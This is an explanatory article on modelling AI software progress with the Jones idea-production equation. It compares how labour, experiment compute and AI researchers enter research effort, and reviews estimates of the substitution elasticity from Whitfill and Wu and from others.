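# Modelling AI software progress with the Jones idea production equation and compute as an input

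## What is the Jones equation for producing ideas, and how is it applied to AI software?

The idea production equation, from the economics of growth, relates the pace of technological progress to research effort and the stock of ideas already found. The economist Charles Jones gave it its usual form in 1995, in a paper on long-run growth in industrialised countries. Since about 2022, researchers have also used it to describe progress in AI software, meaning the algorithms and training data that turn computing power ("compute") into capable AI systems.

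The Jones equation relates research effort to the rate of progress. If a field doubles its research staff, progress might double, or it might rise by less because people get in each other's way. The gain might last, or it might fade as the easy discoveries run out. The equation represents these two effects with separate exponents.

### The equation and its parts

In its basic form the equation reads:

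growth of A = θ × A^φ × R^λ

A is the level of technology, and "growth of A" is the amount A gains per year. R is research effort, which in the simplest case is the number of researchers. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much faster ideas are produced when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas in a year. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) suggests a value below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

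The exponent φ (phi) describes the net effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. Jones sees two opposing effects. Earlier discoveries make today's researchers more productive, which he calls standing on shoulders. But people may also find the obvious ideas first, which makes later ones harder to find, just as each fish is harder to catch than the last in a pond stocked with only a hundred. φ is positive if the first effect is larger and negative if the second is.

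The equation uses the whole stock of ideas, not the stock per person, because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares computers with spreadsheet software. Equipping a million workers takes a million computers, but the spreadsheet program needs to be written only once.

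Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, illustrated how this affects production with a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the storage produced, because the firm can reuse the design. If the firm had also doubled the engineering time and designed a 30-megabyte drive, output would have tripled, so doubling every input, including ideas, more than doubles output.

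A better training algorithm has the same property. Every company that knows it can use it in every training run, whereas an hour of a chip's time can go to only one job. But the algorithm's owner may be able to keep other companies from learning or using it. Romer called this excludability, which he distinguished from rivalry, and gave program code as an example of something that owners can protect by law or encryption.

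### Romer's constant growth and Jones's objection

Romer set both exponents to 1, so dividing his equation by A gives a growth rate that depends only on research effort. A constant research staff then produces the same percentage growth every year, and a permanently larger staff produces permanently faster growth. He justified this choice by arguing that an engineer today is more productive than an equally educated engineer of a century ago because today's engineer can draw on everything others have worked out since.

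Romer acknowledged that his model depended heavily on φ = 1, writing that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He regarded it as an empirical question whether research opportunities were petering out, and he saw no evidence in recent history that they were.

*R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995) disputed Romer's version using data from industrialised economies. Romer's version implied that growth rates should have risen with the number of researchers, but they had not. A companion paper from the same year (Jones, 1995) reported rapid exponential growth in the number of scientists and engineers but no trend in economic growth rates. Jones kept Romer's framework but allowed φ to be less than 1.

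The consequences are easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ, with β = 1 − φ

β (beta) is the difficulty parameter. Whenever it is above zero, each further *percentage* gain takes more effort than the one before. That is compatible with a positive φ, and the two readings are easy to confuse. Take φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and let A rise from 1 to 100. Each researcher now adds ten times as much to A per year as at the start, so in absolute terms old ideas have helped a great deal. But a 1% improvement is now a hundred times as large, and achieving it takes ten times as many people. Ideas have become easier to find by one measure and harder by the other. Only when φ is negative do both measures get worse.

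With β above zero, a constant research staff produces ever slower percentage growth. Steady exponential growth requires R^λ to rise as fast as A^β, which gives a simple rule:

long-run growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. The model explains progress as the result of research, but the long-run pace of progress depends on how fast research inputs grow. For a whole economy, Jones attributes the growth in those inputs to population growth. A one-off doubling of the staff raises the growth rate only temporarily, but it leaves A permanently higher than it would otherwise have been, by a factor of 2^(λ/β).

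The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, or r. If effort grows exponentially, A doubles r times each time cumulative effort doubles.

### The evidence from computer chips

The standard evidence for a positive β comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

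The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the calculation. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, the economists added up the research spending of about thirty semiconductor firms and eleven equipment makers, then divided it by the wage of highly educated workers to get an effective number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold. Under Romer's assumption, the growth rate of chip density should have risen as much. It stayed flat, so research productivity (percentage growth per researcher) must have fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives β ≈ 0.2.

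Chips have a φ of about 0.8, so ideas for improving them have become easier to find in absolute terms. Density rose about three-million-fold over the period while effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary from a Washington think tank, makes this point and calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. The objection to the word "harder" is fair, and Bloom and colleagues grant that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But it doesn't affect the estimate of β, which is defined in terms of percentage gains.

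The estimated 18-fold rise in research effort depends on which research is counted. The figure falls to 8 if only research that firms' patents tie to semiconductors is included, and rises to 347 if only Intel is. The most worrying error would be missing research from the early years, because that would exaggerate the rise. The economists tried to guard against this by including firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild (Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the field's research spending in 1971). No version of the count is close to consistent with constant research productivity.

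In other fields, research gets harder more quickly as progress accumulates. In the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Jones puts β for the economy at about 3, which makes φ about −2 and means that even absolute gains have become harder. For corn and soybeans, he cites β values of around 6 or 7. Each doubling of research effort produced about five doublings of chip density, but only about a third of a doubling of productivity in the US economy.

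Three cautions apply to any use of these numbers, including for AI. First, Bloom and colleagues assumed λ = 1, but steady growth rates determine only the ratio r. If the true λ for chips were 0.75, the same data would imply β = 0.15, and r would still be about five. Second, β depends on how A is measured. Measuring chips by transistors per millimetre instead of per square millimetre would halve the growth rate and double β, even though the underlying history would be the same. Third, β may change over time. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication or clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before falling, which suggests to Bloom and colleagues that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. A single β may therefore fit poorly in a field as young as deep learning.

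### From chips to AI software

Applying the equation to AI requires a measure of the software level, A. In a 2026 newsletter essay, the research group Epoch AI defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. If developers can match an older model with a tenth of the compute, A has risen tenfold. Because this definition measures A proportionally, β is the natural parameter for AI, and the sign of φ matters less.

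Effective compute is the software level, A, multiplied by the physical compute in a training run. If a developer triples its hardware budget while the software level doubles, it has six times the effective compute and can reach the capability that would have taken six times the hardware with the old software.

The definition assumes that the saving is the same at every scale of training, which may be false. It also works poorly for distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's outputs. The small model then seems to need very little compute for its ability, but only because someone has already used the compute to train the larger one, and distillation does not let developers surpass the larger model.

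AI developers use compute in three ways. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, so it is an input to research. Training compute is used in the run that produces a model for use, and is part of effective compute, along with A. Inference compute is used to run finished models, for customers or for the developer's own purposes. The same chips can often do all three jobs, so a company that uses more compute for one has less for the others unless it buys more hardware.

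AI software differs in two ways from the industries that Jones had in mind. First, AI research depends heavily on a machine input, compute. Research in other fields usually needs little equipment: Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) note in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* that US universities spend only about 4% of their direct research budgets on capital equipment and software. For deep learning, they used a Jones-type equation with compute as capital and labour as a separate input, and estimated how strongly research in two computer-vision tasks depends on each. AI researchers need so much compute partly because small tests are misleading. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. A research team with plenty of ideas but few chips could not tell which ideas work. Economists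 have proposed several ways to include this dependence on compute in R, and the choice changes the forecasts considerably.

The other novelty is that the product of the research can do research. A denser chip or a better strain of corn does not go looking for its own successor. A sufficiently capable AI system might, and Jones himself lists the replacement of human researchers by AI among the forces that could raise growth. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives the simplest version. Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips c, and let A stand for the amount of research work they get out of each unit of compute. Research effort is then c × A, and substituting this for R gives:

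growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

A now has two opposing effects on its own growth rate. Better software enlarges the AI research workforce, which raises the rate with strength λ. It also leaves ideas that are harder to find, which lowers the rate with strength β. With fixed hardware, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Existing estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1.

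Epoch AI warns that this version assumes thinking alone drives progress and leaves out experiment compute, so it will overstate the case for acceleration if experiments are indispensable and better software does not greatly reduce the compute they need. The substitution also requires A to measure how efficiently trained models do research, which depends on inference, while much of the available data concerns training efficiency. The two may well move together, but the equation does not guarantee it.

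### Notation in the literature

Authors write the same equation with different letters, and sometimes use the same letter for different things. Besiroglu and colleagues, for instance, use β for the exponent on capital and θ where others use φ. The table lists the equivalent symbols in the main versions. Its last column gives r, the number of doublings of A per doubling of all research inputs.

| Source | Growth equation | φ | β = 1 − φ | λ | r = λ/β |
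|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard form | growth of A = θ A^φ R^λ | φ | 1 − φ | λ | λ/(1 − φ) |
| Romer, 1990 | growth of A = δ H A | 1 | 0 | 1 | unbounded |
| Jones, 2004 | growth of A = ν H^λ A^φ | φ | 1 − φ | λ | λ/(1 − φ) |
| Jones, 2021 | growth rate of A = R^λ A^(−β) | 1 − β | β | λ | λ/β |
| Bloom and colleagues | growth rate of A = α A^(−β) S | 1 − β | β | 1 | 1/β |
| Epoch AI | growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) E^λ | 1 − β | β | λ | r |
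| Besiroglu and colleagues | growth of A = B K^β L^γ A^θ | θ | 1 − θ | β for capital, γ for labour | (β + γ)/(1 − θ) |

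## Where can experiment compute enter the equation?

The Jones equation leaves open what research effort, R, consists of. For AI software, economists and forecasters have filled it with researchers, chips, dollars and several mixtures of these, while keeping the rest of the equation the same:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

A test case shows how much it matters where compute enters the equation. Suppose a company's research labour, L, rises tenfold overnight while its experiment compute, K, and its software level, A, stay the same. Let λ be 0.5 and the compute share γ be 0.4, with units chosen so that L and K both start at 1. The relevant result is the immediate jump in the growth rate of A, before new discoveries make later ones harder to find.

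### Labour alone, or compute alone

The simplest choice is Jones's own, R = L, which leaves compute out, so researchers get in each other's way but never have to wait for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) both start from this labour-only version before adding other inputs. In the test case, the pace of progress rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

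Anyone who fits this version to AI data will also credit researchers with compute's contribution. Suppose a company's staff doubles every year and its compute triples. With γ at 0.4, research effort grows 2.35-fold a year, but headcount only doubles. Dividing software growth by headcount growth then gives a value of r nearly a quarter too high.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go to the other extreme and set R = K:

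growth of A ∝ A^(1−β) × K^λ

Ten times as much labour then makes no difference. They argue that compute may be the main bottleneck in AI research, and say they chose this version partly because it is simple. It links compute directly to capabilities: in the long run, software improves at a rate proportional to the growth of compute, so halving compute growth also halves software growth. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, they forecast that AI would complete tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033, compared with 2029 if past trends had continued.

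Because this model leaves out labour, AI systems in it cannot speed up research by thinking, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from software alone. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour and find that the forecast hardly changes as long as labour and compute grow at similar rates. Compute can therefore stand in for research effort when, for example, a funding squeeze slows hiring and chip purchases together, but not in the case that interests most people, where AI makes labour plentiful and chips stay scarce.

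### A fixed trade-off between labour and compute

That appendix combines the two inputs in the way economists most often do, known as the Cobb-Douglas form:

R = K^γ × L^(1−γ)

With γ at 0.4, 1% more compute adds about 0.4% to research effort and 1% more labour adds about 0.6%, however much of either the company already has. A company that lost half its chips could make up for the loss with 59% more labour. In the test case, R rises fourfold (10^0.6) and the pace of progress doubles (10^0.3).

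Besiroglu and colleagues' equation for computer vision has this form, with separate exponents for capital and labour. So does the forecasting model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems:

growth of A = [L/(1 − f)]^a × C^z × A^(1−β)

C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Human researchers work only on the remaining tasks, so their effective labour doubles when f is 0.5. Kwa describes the parameters as educated guesses, and puts a + z between 0.8 and 1 and labour's share of that total between 12% and 35%. This corresponds to a λ of 0.8 to 1 and a γ of 0.65 to 0.88, so compute matters much more here than in the test case. At the midpoints of those ranges, ten times the labour makes progress about 1.6 times as fast.

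Separate exponents also avoid a problem with λ. A single λ on the whole of R discounts extra chips as well as extra researchers. Duplicated work is a reason to discount extra researchers, but it isn't obvious why it should make extra chips less useful.

The main objection to Cobb-Douglas is that it puts no ceiling on the speed of progress. A company could progress at any speed on a single chip if it had enough labour, or with a single researcher if it had enough compute. According to Kwa, the AI Futures Model, the larger forecasting model on which the METR note builds, uses a different form because it is implausible that infinite compute would produce infinite progress. Kwa replies that near-limitless compute might well allow enormous progress. The ratio of effective labour to compute also changes only 10- to 100-fold over the years that the note simulates, which Kwa thinks is too little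 for the choice of form to matter much.

### Letting the trade-off vary

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a more general form, with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) between research compute and labour:

R = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity, σ, measures how easily a company can swap one input for the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

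Labour may or may not substitute well for compute. Researchers with more time to think can design experiments more carefully and drop the unpromising ones, which saves compute. But they still have to test their ideas eventually, however much they think first. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 for this version of the equation, and at that value ten times as much labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2.4. At σ = 0.5 the factor is 1.5, and as σ approaches zero it falls towards 1, meaning no gain.

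When σ is below 1, a given stock of chips limits how much labour can achieve. At σ = 0.5, even unlimited labour would make progress only 1.6 times as fast, so the first tenfold increase in labour gives most of the possible gain. The limit is much higher when σ is only slightly below 1. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, plots a case with σ at about 0.83 and equal weights on the two inputs, where output can reach 32 times its starting level.

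These numbers partly support Kwa's defence of Cobb-Douglas. With the AI Futures Model's central σ of about 0.87, the factor in the test case is 1.9, compared with 2.0 under Cobb-Douglas. This difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in λ. But if labour rose a millionfold, the factor would be about 12, compared with about 63 under Cobb-Douglas.

CES results also depend on the starting mix of labour and compute. Setting L and K both to 1 at the start assumes that the company now has a balanced mix of the two, with γ as compute's true weight. Yet compute has been growing faster than research staff for years, and companies may already have more chips than their researchers can use well. If the company has ten times as much compute per researcher as a balanced mix would require, then at σ = 0.5 tenfold labour multiplies the pace by 2.5 instead of 1.5. So even an exact value of σ would not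 be enough to work out how much extra labour would raise the pace today.

### Counting experiments near the frontier

If researchers have to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, each test gets more expensive as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in an alternative version, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, E, that a company can afford:

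E = x × (research compute / training compute)

R = F(E, L)

F is again the CES formula. The ratio is the number of full-size training runs the research compute is enough for. The multiplier x accounts for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If results from runs one-thousandth the size carry over reliably to full size, x is 1,000.

A company that triples both its research compute and its training compute does not increase E, because each experiment needs three times as much compute. Much of the extra research compute of the past decade went into larger experiments to match larger models, so effective research effort has grown more slowly than the number of chips. The observed software progress therefore implies higher returns to research effort than if effort had grown as fast as the number of chips.

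The test case holds training compute fixed, so for any given σ the answer is the same as with raw compute. But the estimate of σ is very different. Whitfill and Wu get −0.10 for this version, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments are perfect complements, and a company with ten times the labour but no more experiments would make progress no faster than before.

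This version is hard to apply because E is hard to observe. Whitfill and Wu rely on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. Before adjusting for x, the first figure implies enough compute for a third of a frontier-sized experiment, and the second implies enough for nine. The gap probably comes from different definitions of training.

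Holding x fixed is also a strong assumption if labour is about to become abundant. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers suggested that AI labour could extract significantly more insight from limited compute. It might do so by designing experiments better, running them at smaller scale, or favouring improvements that need no large experiments. If so, x rises with labour, and a shortage of compute slows progress less than the formula implies. How far x can rise depends on how often results from small experiments fail to hold at larger scale.

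### Measuring research effort in dollars

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the world economy, avoids the question of how labour and compute combine by adding up what they cost:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

I is total investment in software research. (GATE's symbol for β is φ, so a positive φ there means ideas get harder to find.) Epoch AI says it chose investment to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and because money becomes a better measure of research effort as AI takes over human work. Users who think human researchers will remain a bottleneck can set λ lower.

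In the test case, the result depends on how the company gets its extra labour. If salaries make up 60% of the research budget and the company increases its staff tenfold at the same wages, spending rises 6.4-fold and progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If the extra labour instead comes from AI systems that have become cheaper to run, on chips the company already pays for, spending doesn't change, so the pace of progress doesn't either. *GATE* models the wider economy, where cheaper AI eventually leads to more investment, but its research equation leaves out the direct effect of the extra AI labour on progress.

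Prices cause a similar problem. If chips halve in price, the same budget buys twice as much compute, but I stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending. They show that the result equals the average growth rate of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending. For example, if a company spends 60% of its budget on labour and 40% on compute, and labour grows by 10% and compute by 20%, research effort grows by 14%.

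This method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the right formula for R. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows it, because it depends on how humans and AI systems differ and on what greater intelligence adds to research, both of which are poorly understood. But the weights are right only if companies divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on chips adds as much as the last dollar spent on salaries. Spending shares also change. After the tenfold hiring in the test case, salaries would be 94% of the budget. In addition, no ready-made price index suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper quickly and wages do not, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on inference for research.

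### Does better software make experiments cheaper?

All of these versions ignore one thing that better software might do for research. Most experiments are training runs, so if A doubles, the same chips might support twice as many of them. To allow for this, multiply experiment compute by the software level:

R = F(A × K, L)

When labour first rises tenfold, A has not yet changed, so progress speeds up by the same factor as before, 2.0 under Cobb-Douglas or 1.5 at σ = 0.5. Once A has also risen tenfold, the company can run ten times as many experiments. Both inputs and R are then ten times as large as at the start, whatever the value of σ. Leaving aside the growing difficulty of new ideas, progress is 3.2 times as fast as at the start. If each experiment still needed as much compute as at the start, the factor would have stayed at 2.0 or 1.5.

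The effect is stronger when AI systems do all the research, because the amount of AI labour also rises in proportion to A. Better software then increases both inputs at the same rate, so R grows in proportion to A even if labour and compute are strong complements. A fixed stock of chips would no longer cap research effort, and most of the dispute over σ would matter little.

This version fits small experiments well. A researcher comparing two training methods might need a small model with a certain level of capability, because the difference between the methods doesn't show up below that level. With better software, training a model to that level takes less compute, so the researcher can run more comparisons on the same chips.

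The saving disappears if experiments have to match the size of the latest models. Suppose a company's final training run uses its whole cluster for 100 days, and then its software becomes twice as efficient. It could reproduce the old model in 50 days, but its competitors are moving ahead, so it spends the full 100 days on a better model. A full-size test of any idea for that model also takes 100 days, so the company can run no more experiments than before. In Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version, A raises effective research compute and effective training compute by the same proportion, so it cancels out of their ratio.

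One reply is that the company could aim for a fixed level of capability instead of the frontier, and keep finding ways to reach it with less compute. Each improvement would then reduce the compute needed for the next full-size test. This might suit a company that already has capable AI researchers and wants to run more of them. It would be less useful to a company looking for methods whose benefits only appear in larger models.

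Experiments consist mostly of training, while AI researchers run on inference, so experiments and AI researchers may also become more efficient at different rates. If they are complements, the one that improves more slowly will limit overall progress. The difference in rates may shrink if more experiments involve running models to produce training data.

For research as a whole, multiplying K by all of A is therefore probably too generous, and leaving A out is probably too strict. A natural compromise would be to raise A to a power between 0 and 1, but the right power would depend on what share of useful experiments can be small. Most forecasters have left A out. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, cognitive labour grows in proportion to the software level while experiment compute stays constant.

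The choice also affects estimates made from past data. If better software has been making experiments cheaper, the effective price of research compute has fallen faster than chip rental prices. Whitfill and Wu's figure of 2.58, which relies on rental prices, would then overstate how easily labour and compute replace each other.

### Compute that does the researchers' work

Chips can also contribute to research by running AI researchers, and this compute belongs on the labour side of the equation. Ord, like Epoch AI, assumes that AI does all the research. Labour is then compute multiplied by software efficiency, A, so with fixed chips it can rise tenfold only if software becomes ten times as efficient.

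Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this treats research labour as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In Tadepalli's example, this would mean that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

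Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. AI can do a share α of them, and humans have to do the rest. The chips that run AI researchers supply X units of labour, where X is the number of chips multiplied by the research work AI gets out of each one. As long as AI labour is plentiful enough to cover the tasks it can do, research effort is:

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

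This formula resembles Whitfill and Wu's, but σ and X mean different things. Here σ measures how well one research task can replace another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, so tasks are complements. X is a supply of workers, not experiments.

For the test case, suppose AI can do 40% of tasks and supplies 40% of the labour. If human and AI labour both rise tenfold, progress becomes 3.2 times as fast, as in the labour-only version. If only the number of humans rises tenfold, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If only AI labour rises tenfold, because AI has become cheaper to run, progress becomes just 1.3 times as fast. The AI systems finish their 40% of the tasks quickly, but the project still has to wait for humans to do the other 60%. Extra AI labour helps much more if AI can also do a larger share of the tasks.

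Tadepalli says the model leaves out experiment and training compute and so cannot show whether a shortage of either would stop an acceleration. The model describes how AI labour replaces human labour, whereas Whitfill and Wu's equations describe how labour replaces experiments.

A complete account would need to include compute for both AI researchers and experiments, since they compete for the same chips. Under Cobb-Douglas with γ = 0.4, a company whose research is fully automated would do best to give 40% of its research chips to experiments and 60% to AI researchers.

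### Research judgement in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines several of these ideas. It calculates research effort in stages.

It starts with coding labour, which comes from human programmers and from chips that run automated coders. The model spreads this labour across many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other (σ of about 0.33), so tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. It then applies diminishing returns to each input separately, raising coding labour to the power 0.5 and experiment compute to the power 0.65. A CES formula with σ at about 0.87 combines the two into the rate at which the company gets through experiments. The last step multiplies that rate by research judgement, which the model's authors call "taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them:

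R = judgement × F(K^0.65, L^0.5)

By default, the model sets the judgement of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7 times that of the median researcher. AI judgement improves as effective compute grows.

The AI Futures Model therefore belongs with the versions that use CES and raw compute, with automated coders added on the labour side. Its distinguishing feature is judgement, which multiplies everything else. This means progress can speed up despite a shortage of chips, because better software leads to better judgement, and better judgement gets more progress out of the same experiments without reducing the compute each one needs. In the test case, ten times the coding labour makes progress 1.9 times as fast if judgement stays the same, and 3.9 times as fast if judgement also doubles.

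It is hard to say how far to rely on this, because nobody has measured how much judgement can improve beyond that of the best human researchers. METR's note leaves out research judgement. Kwa regards early research judgement as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, and estimates that modelling it separately would add about six parameters.

### The versions side by side

The last column of the table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour rises tenfold, with λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.4. F is the CES formula. The AI Futures Model uses its own exponents instead of λ.

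| Version | Research effort, R | Where it appears | What it leaves out | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | L | Jones; starting point for Cunningham and colleagues | Any need for experiments | 3.2 |
| Compute alone | K | Whitfill and colleagues | Any effect of labour | 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas | K^γ × L^(1−γ) | METR; Besiroglu and colleagues | Any ceiling on what labour can do with fixed compute | 2.0 |
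| CES, raw compute | F(K, L) | Whitfill and Wu; Davidson | Rising cost of experiments as models grow | 2.4 at σ = 2.58; 1.5 at σ = 0.5 |
| CES, near-frontier experiments | F(E, L) | Whitfill and Wu | Improvement in what small tests can show | 1 at σ = 0; 1.5 at σ = 0.5 |
| Total spending | Dollars invested | *GATE* | The mix of inputs and their prices | 2.5 if the company hires people; 1 if AI gets cheaper to run |
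| Compute multiplied by software level | F(A × K, L) | Proposed variant of the CES form | Experiments that must match the latest models in size | 2.0 at σ = 1 and 1.5 at σ = 0.5, both rising as A grows |
| Compute as AI labour | Human and AI labour, combined across tasks | Tadepalli; simpler version in Ord | Experiment and training compute | 3.2 if all labour rises; 1.3 if only AI labour does |
| AI Futures Model | Judgement × F(K^0.65, L^0.5) | AI Futures Project | Cheaper experiments through better software | 1.9 with judgement unchanged |

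## What does the evidence say about how much compute and labour each contribute?

The two parameters to measure are the compute share, γ, and the elasticity of substitution, σ. γ describes the effect of giving a company slightly more chips or researchers than it has now, so a single year's accounts give some indication of it. σ matters when the ratio of chips to researchers changes a lot. Estimating it requires observing companies change this ratio and knowing why it changed.

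### Estimating σ from prices

Whitfill and Wu made the main attempt to measure σ at leading AI companies. Their method assumes that a company buys its research effort as cheaply as it can, so its response to changing prices reveals σ. For research compute K, staff L, wage w and price of compute r, the CES formula implies:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to compute prices. If companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they use only about three times as much, σ is 0.5.

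Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. They fitted the line above with a separate constant for each company and got a slope of 2.58. For the version that counts near-frontier experiments, they added a term for training compute, and the slope fell to −0.10. The larger of the two standard errors they report gives a 95% range of about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second.

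The two versions disagree because they price the same purchases differently. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold while a company's wages and headcount stay the same, and the company responds by using 100 times as much compute for both research and training. Measured in raw compute, a tenfold price change has led to a 100-fold change in the ratio of compute to labour, so σ is 2.

We can instead count experiments. A full-size experiment now needs 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number per employee. It has not replaced any experiments with labour despite the higher cost, so σ is 0.

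The real companies followed roughly this pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages did. The regressions cannot show which of these two prices matters to researchers. That depends on how many of their ideas they have to test at full size.

### The missing figures for research compute

The study's weakest data are on research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it by company and year, so they divided each company's training compute by three, based on the press report on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

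This ratio conflicts with the estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published accounts when they listed their shares. Final training runs made up 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

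If the assumed ratio between research and training compute is wrong by the same factor everywhere, the estimate of σ is unaffected, because the error only shifts the constant. A change in the true ratio over time would bias the estimate. For example, if research compute grew faster than training compute, the true response to falling prices was larger than the regression shows.

Assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute weakens the near-frontier estimate most, because it implies that the number of full-size experiments a company has enough compute to run never changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge this and warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

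Holding training compute fixed in the regression also holds research compute fixed, so only headcount can vary. The −0.10 then means that, at a given level of training compute, a 1% rise in the relative price of labour went with about 0.1% *more* staff. We would expect this if labour and experiments cannot replace each other, but also if the companies were growing fast for other reasons.

Errors in the training-compute figures add to the problem, because the same figures appear on both sides of the regression, which tends to lower the estimate of σ. These shared errors also weaken an argument Whitfill and Wu make against their raw-compute version. They reason that if that version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the slope. The slope did change, but the shared errors could account for some of the change.

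Their other data are patchy too. Headcounts include product and operations staff. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. The remaining wage data come mostly from job adverts and salary websites. Compute prices are cloud rental rates for the chips each company probably used.

Whitfill and Wu reran the regressions in several ways, with these estimates of σ:

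| Variation | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Only price changes linked to local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That seems too generous for the raw-compute column, where one change in the price data takes σ from well above 1 (2.58) to slightly below it (0.89). When labour rises tenfold, as in the last section's test case, progress becomes 2.4 times as fast with the higher σ and 1.9 times as fast with the lower one. The difference grows as more labour is added, because the speedup can't exceed about 46 times with the lower σ but has no limit with the higher one.

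If researchers became more productive for some unrelated reason, their wages and their use of compute might both rise, which would look like substitution in the regression. The estimate in the last row of the table should avoid this problem because it uses only the differences in pay that follow local wage levels.

It does not address the possibility that research itself has come to need more compute. Over this decade, AI developers learned how much they could gain from larger models. If γ rose as a result, compute per employee would have risen even without any substitution, and the regression would wrongly attribute the increase to cheaper chips. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

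### Borrowing σ from other industries

There is no reliable estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI, so some forecasters have used estimates for labour and capital in the rest of the economy. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion have cited an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson says economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, all of which would make labour and capital complements.

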